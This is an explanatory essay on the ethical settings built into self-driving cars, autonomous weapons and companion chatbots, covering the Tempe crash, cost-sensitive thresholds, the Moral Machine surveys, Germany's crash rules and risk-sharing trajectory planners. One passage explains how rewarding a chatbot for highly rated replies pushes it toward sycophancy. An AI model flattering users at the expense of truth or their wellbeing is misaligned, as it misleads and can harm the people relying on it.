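# Moral choices built into self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and companion chatbots

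## How a moral choice gets built into a machine

Self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and companion chatbots now act on people without a person directing each act. All of them run into situations where somebody has to lose something. A car may have to delay its passenger to keep a cyclist safe, and a chatbot talking with a user in distress may have to choose between protecting the user's privacy and trying to save the user's life. Engineers, managers and officials settle many of these conflicts months or years ahead, in the software and in the rules for its use. Much of the ethical and legal debate about such machines concerns what those people decided, why, and whether they had the right to decide it.

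A self-driving car senses the road with several instruments at once. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the test car Uber was running in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. The software uses these signals to identify each object, predict where it will go and plan the car's path. The car then steers, brakes and accelerates to follow that path. It can injure its own passengers and people in other vehicles, but it can most easily kill vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and anyone else without a vehicle body around them.

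An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors may pick up heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals, and it fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It can kill enemy fighters, but also a civilian whose truck fits the profile. Most autonomous weapons in use today attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and a human supervisor can usually call them off. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that armed forces are loosening these limits.

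A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not it was sold for that purpose. It takes in what the user types or says, and often a record of earlier conversations. It can usually only produce words, though a company can also connect it to a crisis line or a system that alerts a relative. The user is the person most exposed to harm, and may take bad advice or come to depend on the chatbot. A user may also harm someone else if the chatbot encourages a grievance.

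### The five forms

A built-in moral choice is a rule, weight, threshold, default or training goal that fixes in advance whose interests give way in a conflict. A rough test is whether two competent engineers who agree on all the facts but care differently about the people affected would have reason to set it differently. They would have reason to disagree about the point at which a car slams on its brakes, but not about how a routine converts miles to kilometres.

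A rule prescribes an action whenever some condition holds. Uber's test car had a rule for crashes it could no longer avoid. If the hardest braking the software allowed would not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, instead of braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact. The human operator was supposed to take over.

A weight sets how much one consideration counts against another. A self-driving car can choose its path with a cost function, a formula that scores each possible action so the system can pick the lowest score. The penalty for passing close to a cyclist is one such weight, and raising it gives the cyclist more room but makes the passenger's trip longer. Formulas for sharing risk among road users use similar weights.

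A threshold is the level of probability or severity at which a system acts. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, for example, Misselhorn asks how long a care system in an old person's home should wait before informing the relatives that the person has not moved. A short wait reduces the person's privacy and independence, but they might die if the system waits too long.

A default applies when no other setting does. Uber's software classified objects it could not identify as "other" and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path.

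A training goal is the result that a learning system is rewarded for. For example, a company might reward a companion chatbot for replies that users rate highly. Users tend to give agreeable replies high ratings, so the training pushes the chatbot towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. This can happen without anyone at the company writing an instruction to flatter users.

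### Machines that reason about morality

None of these forms requires a machine that thinks about right and wrong. Misselhorn sets out a classification by the philosopher James Moor, in which "implicit ethical agents" are devices whose construction reflects certain values, like a cockpit alarm that goes off when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. The values can be bad, as in a slot machine designed to keep people playing for as long as possible and take as much of their money as possible. An "explicit ethical agent" would recognise morally relevant information, process it and reach a moral decision, roughly as a chess program represents a position and works out a move. Implicit agents already have moral choices built into them, and explicit agents would too, since somebody would still have to decide which facts the machine treats as morally relevant.

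People still build choices into a system that learns, but they do it through the goal and the training data, which makes those choices harder to trace to any one output. Misselhorn doubts that the decisions of advanced systems really belong to their designers. The Go-playing program AlphaGo beat some of the world's best players with moves that its programmers could not have anticipated one by one, and a car or a care robot that learns may be similar. Misselhorn's doubt is justified for individual moves, but AlphaGo's developers did fix what counted as winning.

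### Technical errors

The Tempe car killed a woman in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's reconstruction of the crash makes it possible to mostly separate the errors from the choices.

The radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then back and forth between the two, then as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which was an error. But Uber's engineers had designed the software to discard its record of where she had been each time the label changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an imminent collision, then held off braking for one second, also by design. Uber told investigators that it had added this pause because false alarms could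 make the car manoeuvre violently and unnecessarily. The car was doing 39 mph just before it hit her. It had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Everyone involved would like to get rid of wrong labels, but removing the pause has a drawback. The car would brake hard more often for obstacles that aren't there, which is unpleasant for the people inside and dangerous for anyone following closely. Keeping the pause takes away one second of braking when the pedestrian is real. Better sensors reduce this conflict, but as long as they make any mistakes, somebody has to decide how many of each kind to accept.

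The software was only partly to blame for the death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal cell phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

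### Choices on the spot, and who approves the target

A driver decides in the moment whether to swerve around a particular child, while the person who writes a self-driving car's settings decides in advance for every child the fleet will meet, without seeing any of them. Deciding in advance is an advantage in some ways, because it allows time to think and consult others, but any mistake is repeated wherever the software runs.

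A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions which a human must approve. It differs from an autonomous weapon in who makes the final decision to use force, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A landmine counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, although it may contain no computer. The ICRC also notes that an AI program that sifts surveillance data and feeds its results to a weapon does not make that weapon autonomous as long as there is a human decision-maker.

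Somebody who approves a proposed strike can look at the particular building and hour, but the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The ICRC therefore argues that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, over the whole area and period in which it is active. It thinks this is feasible only under tight limits on where, when and against what the weapon operates.

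In practice, the distinction between human and machine decisions can be small. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI warns that people rely too much on the output of decision-support systems. An officer who approves everything on the screen adds little judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. On that account, a change of orders could make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous without any change to its hardware. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further and count the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The US government is also revisiting its definitions, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an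 update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days.

The built-in choices remain even with human approval. A threshold determines which buildings the program proposes, and the officer never sees those that score below it.

### Leaving a matter open

A company can't avoid these choices by taking no position, because the machine will do something in every situation it meets, including those nobody wrote an instruction for. Its defaults and training determine what it does there, and the result may favour one person over another, so a gap in the specification distributes harm just as an instruction would. The NTSB found that the design of the Tempe car "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", an omission that left people who cross away from crosswalks worse off.

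The definition above concerns what the settings fix, whether or not anyone thought about it, so an engineer who never considered jaywalkers can still have built in a moral choice. One can object that a choice requires somebody to have considered the matter. The objection has some force as a point about blame, since overlooking a risk is different from accepting it. It also feeds the worry about responsibility gaps, which are harms for which nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame. But once a company has been told about an oversight, leaving it uncorrected is a choice in the ordinary sense as well.

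A standard machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, answers "yes" when it estimates the probability of "yes" at above 50%. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that such programs implicitly treat all mistakes as equally bad, so that missing a cancer counts the same as frightening a healthy patient. Hardly anyone believes these mistakes are equally bad, but leaving the threshold at 50% treats them as if they were.

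### The threshold rule

A simple rule sets the threshold for a machine that must either act or not act on a possible danger. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, F the loss from a false alarm (acting when there is no danger), and M the loss from a miss (failing to act when there is one). Assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

If the machine acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × M. Acting is better when

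(1 − *p*) × F < *p* × M.

Adding *p* × F to both sides gives F < *p* × (F + M), and therefore

*p* > F / (F + M).

The threshold depends only on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), so the machine should act when the probability reaches 1%. If a miss is 9 times worse, it should act at 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in a standard classifier. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it may therefore be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

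The same rule gives very different settings for the three machines:

- A car whose makers judge hitting a person 99 times worse than braking hard for nothing should brake when there is a 1% chance that the uncertain shape ahead is a person in its path.
- For a weapon the false alarm is the graver mistake, and if killing a civilian by misidentification is 99 times worse than letting a real target go, it should not fire below 99%.
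- A chatbot whose makers judge missing a suicidal user 9 times worse than an unneeded intervention should step in at 10%, although nine out of ten users right at that line are in no danger.

The rule also works backwards, which may be its most useful feature for an outsider. Anyone who knows a machine's threshold can work out how its makers weighed one kind of error against the other. The medical paper *Extensions to decision curve analysis* considers a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times worse than a needless biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way.

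The effective threshold isn't always visible. Ling and Sheng show that changing the mix of training examples can have the same effect as moving the threshold. If a developer keeps all the examples of real danger but only one in nine of the harmless ones, a classifier with the usual 50% threshold should behave like one with a 10% threshold trained on the original data. An inspector who looked only at the threshold would wrongly conclude that the company weighs both errors equally. Elkan recommends training on the unaltered data and then explicitly accounting for how bad each kind of error is. The reasons given are technical, but this also makes the moral choice easier to find.

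The formula needs probabilities that are roughly right, but when a chatbot estimates 10%, the true figure might be 2% or 30%. The harm from an error also varies from case to case, since failing to brake for a pedestrian is worse at 45 mph than at 15. The formula assumes a choice between full braking and none, though a car can also slow down a little. The most serious problem is moral, because the formula puts F and M on a single scale even when the passenger bears one and the pedestrian bears the other. It also can't accommodate the view that certain harms should never be traded against others.

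### Where the numbers come from

Ling and Sheng note that work in their field usually takes the costs of errors as given. Somebody has to set those costs and have a reason for judging a miss 99 times worse than a false alarm rather than 9 times worse. Five justifications recur across cars, weapons and chatbots, and they can conflict. For example, the setting most people prefer may be illegal or may not save the most lives.

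- Less total harm: the setting leads to fewer deaths and injuries overall, which Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, call the moral and economic basis of self-driving cars.
- Legality: the law allows or requires the setting, as when the US Department of Defense requires those who use autonomous weapons to follow the law of war.
- Consent: the people who bear the risk agreed to it, which a passenger or a chatbot's user may have done and a pedestrian has not.
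- Public preference: most people, when asked, want the machine to behave this way.
- Moral limits that no benefit overrides: some things are off the table whatever the totals come to, such as choosing crash victims by their personal attributes, which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out in 2017.

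## Choosing between lives in an unavoidable crash

Public preferences and moral limits conflict most openly when a car can't save everyone in a crash. Suppose the brakes fail, and the car can either carry on into three pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. Researchers have collected tens of millions of opinions on cases like this. Some of these researchers have proposed that cars act on the results, but Germany has banned cars from making some of the choices that respondents preferred.

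### From trolleys to cars

The case comes from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will usually kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) traces the problem to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot was discussing abortion and the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm can be permissible as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause it on purpose. Judith Jarvis Thomson analysed the problem in more detail from 1976, and neither she nor Foot was offering practical guidance for drivers.

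Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about the car version of the dilemma in six online surveys. In the first, 76% of 182 participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval averaged 23%. Participants in a third survey leaned towards sacrifice even when they imagined a family member in the car with them.

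Participants didn't want to buy a car that minimised deaths, though. Their median likelihood of buying one was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each is tempted to ride in one that doesn't.

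The usual remedy for a social dilemma is a law that binds everybody. Participants mostly opposed one, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with such a law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law might therefore delay the switch to safer cars and cause more deaths than it prevented. That is a lot to infer from a questionnaire that paid participants 25 cents and asked about a product nobody could yet buy, and the researchers acknowledge that these attitudes may not last.

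### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then joined a much larger project, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Its website, built as a kind of game, gathered 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and pictures of two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 dilemmas in a row.

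The dilemmas varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, legal crossing or jaywalking, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The team used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor shifts people's choices while the others vary too. The probability of sparing the young was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing the old, which means that people choosing between the two would spare the young about three times in four.

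Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. They cared little whether the car swerved or whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious respondents leaned the same way on every factor.

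Countries fell into three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one covers Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a stronger one, and they were also more inclined to spare women and less inclined to put humans before pets. In countries with more economic inequality, people treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers.

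Chen and colleagues, who reused the data in 2026, conclude that no single ethical framework for cars is likely to be accepted everywhere. This may be too pessimistic, since the three clusters differ largely in how much weight they give each preference. A regulator asking only whether cars should put people before pets would get the same answer in all three.

### Turning answers into votes

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that could choose for a car which lives to spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers built it from about 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine users.

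The system describes each possible outcome as a list of 23 numbers, *x*, which record things like how many women, children or dogs are involved and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. From each user's past choices, it learns a list of weights, β, one for every number. The user's score for an outcome is the weighted sum

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃.

In the model, the further one outcome's score exceeds another's, the more likely the user is to choose it. The researchers average the weights of all 1.3 million users into a single list beforehand, because a car can't run a million separate models in a split second. In a crash, the car would score each available outcome with the averaged weights and pick the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that many common voting rules, applied to the averaged model, would accept the same outcome, so nobody has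 to decide which rule is fairest. They intend the system only for cases where every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't specify what to do.

In 3,000 two-option test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as a fuller vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. This measures how well averaging approximates the vote, not whether the vote is morally right.

Averaging weights also differs slightly from counting votes. Suppose two users each have a score difference of −1 against an outcome, and a third has +3 in favour of it. The average is +1/3, so the car would choose that outcome even though two of the three users would probably vote against it. Such reversals appear to be rare in this data, given the 98.2% figure.

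A more serious problem is the quality of the answers. Users made about 14 comparisons each, very few for estimating 23 weights, and some probably clicked without much thought. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out over so many people. Random mistakes do cancel out, but a prejudice that most users share would remain after averaging.

### The argument from public preference

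The case for letting such surveys decide can be set out in four premises:

1. Cars will meet crashes in which they can't spare everyone, so somebody has to fix the choice in advance.
2. Moral philosophers have not agreed on a principle that settles it.
3. When the experts can't agree, the choice should follow what the public prefers.
4. Surveys like the Moral Machine measure what the public prefers.

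Cars should therefore choose the way survey respondents prefer. Noothigattu and colleagues come close to this position, although they would like to add ethical and legal principles to the system over time.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, dispute the claim that the surveys measure what people want. The Moral Machine made visitors choose which group to kill and had no option for treating both alike. Bigman and Gray ran a simpler version with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain, and gave roughly half of them a third option, treating both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it.

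Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out in their published answer, *Reply to*, that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. One could just as accurately describe the third option as killing children and old people indiscriminately, and fewer people would then pick it. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though it was still 92.6% for gender.

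The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from a page where users could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the settings still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common setting for gender and fitness was equal treatment. The one clear reversal was on social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result, but the pattern was similar among users who moved them.

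The evidence that people want cars to discriminate by gender or status is weak. Whether they want cars to favour the young is still disputed, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while people who used the slider favoured the young.

The samples are also skewed. Moral Machine users chose to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the "tech-savvy population" interested in driverless cars. Someone without internet access who walks along a busy road every day has as much at stake as they do. It is also unclear which preference should count, because Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but preferred to buy cars that would protect their passengers.

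Better surveys could fix much of this, but they would not show that a car should do what most people prefer. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, and hardly anyone would conclude that cars should act on it. The Moral Machine left race out, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that this omission was an ethical choice. Somebody decided before the first vote that certain preferences should not count, so that decision can't have come from the vote. LaCroix objects on similar grounds to grading an algorithm's ethics by how closely it matches survey answers, because the grade measures agreement with average opinion.

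The Moral Machine's defenders mostly make a weaker claim. Awad and colleagues write that officials should not treat the data as the final word, and need not let cars favour children just because the public does. They want officials to know what people think because people who find a car's ethics repellent may refuse to buy it or share the road with it. This claim doesn't assume that the choice should follow public preference, so the example about race doesn't count against it. But it also gives officials much less guidance, because they still have to find a reason for the rule after reading the survey. LaCroix notes that three of the Moral Machine researchers also signed the voting proposal, which goes well beyond informing officials.

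### Germany's rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission led by a former constitutional judge. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules. Designers must first try to prevent dilemmas from arising. If harm is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people, which Moral Machine users also wanted. But the rules strictly prohibit any distinction between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. Awad and colleagues warn that officials who adopt this ban should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

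The Commission is less clear about numbers. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, yet says that programming cars in general to reduce injuries "may be justifiable". It reconciles the two by arguing that the programmer doesn't know who will be hurt. A setting that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including the person it eventually kills. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Sacrificing particular innocent people to save others, however, would reduce them to mere instruments. The Constitutional Court gave that reason in 2006 when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners.

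The condition of equal risk is hard to meet, because a car that always spares the larger group protects people who walk in groups more than people who walk alone. The Ethics Commission also admits it reached no consensus on cases where several people are already in danger and the only remaining choice is how to save the most.

The ban on considering age is the hardest to defend on this reasoning. Most people live through both youth and old age, so a rule that favours the young could in principle give everyone a longer expected life. But someone already seventy when the cars arrive would face the added risk without ever having had the extra protection when young.

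The rules are also hard to apply to a car's own passengers. People who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't, but the Commission also says that nobody has a duty to give up their own life for others. Its example is a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead and a cliff at the side. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff. A programmer who builds in that choice makes it on the driver's behalf, which the Commission regards as a threat to human self-determination. However, a programmer who keeps the car on the road has decided what happens to the children. If each owner picked the setting, the driver would regain the decision, but the children would still have no say.

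Parliament followed the Commission on personal characteristics. Section 1e of the government's bill, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires the car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weight their lives by personal characteristics. A later Deutscher Bundestag document dates the resulting Act to 12 July 2021. The Bavarian research institute bidt cites the amended Road Traffic Act among the rules that prohibit such decisions. The bill's clause doesn't mention the number of victims, so it leaves open the question the Commission couldn't agree on.

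### How much the rare cases matter

Many critics think the debate is about crashes that hardly ever happen. Chen and colleagues summarise an argument by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids that the trolley problem is a poor model of driving. A real driver doesn't know the outcomes for certain and faces a situation that keeps changing, so the task is mostly to manage probabilities.

Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even unlikely events will occur once millions of self-driving cars are on the road, and that the software needs a rule for them in any case. Awad and colleagues add that nobody knows how often human drivers face such dilemmas, because drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them.

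These replies show that a car needs some rule for dilemmas, but the rule could be very simple. The car could stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, without identifying anybody's age. Bigman and Gray note that ignoring personal features is also closer to what the technology can do. In 2017 the Ethics Commission wrote that no system could yet reliably predict the harm from each possible crash.

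A better reason to study the dilemmas is that they reveal priorities, such as how people rank a passenger against a pedestrian, that are hard to see in ordinary driving, where many other considerations are involved. But these priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that braking in a straight line gives each of three pedestrians a 20% chance of dying, while swerving gives the lone passenger a 70% chance. Someone who always spares the larger group would swerve, but someone who wants the fewest expected deaths would stay on course, because that gives 0.6 expected deaths rather than 0.7. Both people would give the same answers in the Moral Machine, because every death in it was certain.

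The same difficulty arises in ordinary driving. To decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist, engineers need to know how much extra risk to the passenger is acceptable for a given reduction in the cyclist's risk, and Moral Machine users never answered that question.

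## Sharing risk among road users in ordinary driving

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving closer to the truck puts the car's passenger in more danger, because the truck is much heavier, and moving closer to the cyclist puts the cyclist in more danger. Geisslinger (2024) uses this case in a doctoral thesis from Munich, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, to show that a car distributes risk even when nothing goes wrong. The car has to be somewhere in its lane, so its software can't avoid the choice.

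Speed and following distance also distribute risk. A car that drives faster past a row of parked cars saves its passenger time, while most of the added danger falls on anyone who steps out from between them. A longer gap to the car in front protects the people in both cars by making a rear-end crash less likely, but it slows the passenger and the traffic behind. Each choice changes the chance of an injury only slightly, but over millions of trips these choices affect how many people get hurt and whether they were inside or outside the car.

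Bonnefon and colleagues found that buyers want cars that protect their passengers, which gives manufacturers a reason to favour passengers over other road users. A company could do this by having its cars keep a little further from trucks and a little closer to cyclists, and hardly anyone would notice.

### How the planner picks a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software meant to share this risk fairly. It is a planner, the program that decides where the car will drive over the next few seconds, and it repeats four steps throughout the trip:

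1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for each road user.
2. It sorts the paths by validity, checking whether the car can physically follow them, whether they lead to a collision and whether their risk stays below a cap.
3. It scores the paths in the best available category with a cost function.
4. It selects the path with the lowest cost, and starts again at the next time step.

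Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, or R = *p* × H. A neural network predicts where each road user is most likely to go, with a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around that prediction. The planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability that the car will collide with each road user. This calculation accounts for uncertainty about what people will do next, but not for failures to detect or identify them, which played a large part in the Tempe crash.

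Harm runs from 0, when nobody is hurt, to 1. Geisslinger measures it as the probability that the crash causes an injury of level three or higher on a standard medical scale. It depends heavily on how much the crash changes a road user's speed. If A collides with B, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which the two come together, and the fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of the shock. If a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 47 km/h and the car's by about 3. An S-shaped curve then converts the change in speed into harm:

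H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users. The last constant depends on the point of impact.

The harm model also contains moral choices. It ignores property damage and, in line with the German ban, personal characteristics. Geisslinger and colleagues decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so a crash with a 30% chance of killing someone can score the same as one with a 30% chance of causing a serious nonfatal injury. In the crash records, an impact on the driver's side looked worse than the same impact on the other side because the passenger seat is more often empty. The researchers removed this difference so that the planner wouldn't favour drivers over front-seat passengers.

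The danger to each road user changes from moment to moment along a path. The planner uses the highest value of *p* × H as that road user's risk for the whole path, because adding up the values would count the same possible collision many times.

The cap in step 2 is the maximum acceptable risk, R_max. The planner may choose a path above the cap only if no path below it is available, and it then chooses by risk alone, ignoring speed and comfort. Geisslinger tested this with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. Without a cap, the car overtook because the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the penalty for the risk. With a cap of 0.0000001, it stayed behind the scooter, although the software contained no rule about overtaking or safe distances.

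Geisslinger and colleagues compare the cap to a speed limit, which also sets how much danger a society accepts in exchange for mobility. They don't propose a value for the cap. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), a follow-up paper, makes a first attempt at one by comparing self-driving cars with other means of transport.

### The risk formula

The total cost of each path that passes the checks is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost that penalises slow progress. The risk cost combines four terms. Let n be the number of road users, including the car itself.

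- J_B is the average risk. It equals the sum of everyone's risks divided by n, and minimising it follows the utilitarian idea of doing the least harm overall.
- J_E measures inequality. It takes the difference in risk between every pair of road users and averages those differences.
- J_M stands for the worst-off. It is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The power shrinks it to roughly the size of the other terms.
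- J_R accounts for responsibility. Each road user gets a number *r* from 0 up to, but not including, 1 for their share in creating the danger, and J_R is the sum of everyone's *r* × R.

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M determine how much each consideration counts:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R.

This is the version in Geisslinger's thesis. The formula in the 2022 preprint repeats J_B in the last place, which would cancel the first term, but the preprint's text describes J_R there. The preprint also omits the division by n. Because J_B is an average and J_R is a sum, a person's own risk would then enter these two terms with the weight w_B(1/n − *r*). With three road users and an *r* of 0.5, that weight is negative, so a path could get a better score for putting the responsible person in more danger. Dividing by n makes the weight w_B(1 − *r*)/n, which stays positive, so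 a responsible person's risk counts for less in the average.

The thesis also explains why the planner doesn't rely on a single principle. Minimising J_B alone can put all the risk on one person for a small gain overall. Minimising J_E alone would mean choosing certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first outcome is equal. Using J_M alone would mean accepting certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people to avoid a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to each.

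### A cyclist and two drivers

A car's choice of path can depend heavily on the weights. For example, it could take path A, which passes close to a cyclist, or path B, which gives the cyclist more room but passes closer to an oncoming car.

| | Car's occupant | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | J_B | J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Path B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.067 |

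The risks on path A add up to 0.9 and those on path B to 1.1, so J_B favours A. For J_E, the three pairwise differences on path A are 0.6, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.4. On path B they are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so J_E favours B. With w_M and J_R set to zero, path A has the lower cost when

0.300 w_B + 0.400 w_E < 0.367 w_B + 0.067 w_E,

which simplifies to w_E / w_B < 0.2. If equality counts for less than a fifth as much as total risk, the car passes close to the cyclist. If it counts for more, the two people in cars take on extra risk to protect the cyclist, even though the total is higher.

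Real risks are thousands of times smaller than these, but dividing all six by the same number wouldn't change the tipping point. The equality term doesn't quite match the argument that path B is defensible because the passenger benefits from the trip and the cyclist doesn't. The oncoming driver doesn't benefit either, and path B quadruples that driver's risk.

### The simulation results

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their "ethical" planner, which gave all its principles equal weight, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which doesn't calculate risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the car's own risk was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others, especially vulnerable road users, was much lower with the ethical one. However, simulated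 crashes did similar harm to people outside the car with both planners. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

Geisslinger later repeated the test in a thesis, using weights from a survey: 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. Geisslinger also tested planners that each used only one of the principles. The figures below show the total harm from all the crashes, so 15 corresponds very roughly to 15 serious injuries.

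| Planner | Own car | All others | Vulnerable road users (included in "all others") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only (J_B) | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only (J_E) | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only (J_M) | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

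Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users. Total harm fell by only 2%, so most of that harm shifted, mostly to people in other vehicles but also to the car's own occupants. Harm to people in other vehicles (the "all others" figure minus the figure for vulnerable road users) rose from 3.16 to 4.23. That may well be a fair exchange, since people in vehicles have more protection.

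The case for combining several principles looks weak on these numbers. The planner that minimised total risk alone protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the ethical planner did, and protected everyone else slightly better. Most of the benefit seems to come from counting other people's risk at all. Used alone, the worst-off principle protected vulnerable road users less well than the selfish planner did, probably because it ignores how likely each harm is. Equality alone protected them best but led to about a third more total harm than J_B.

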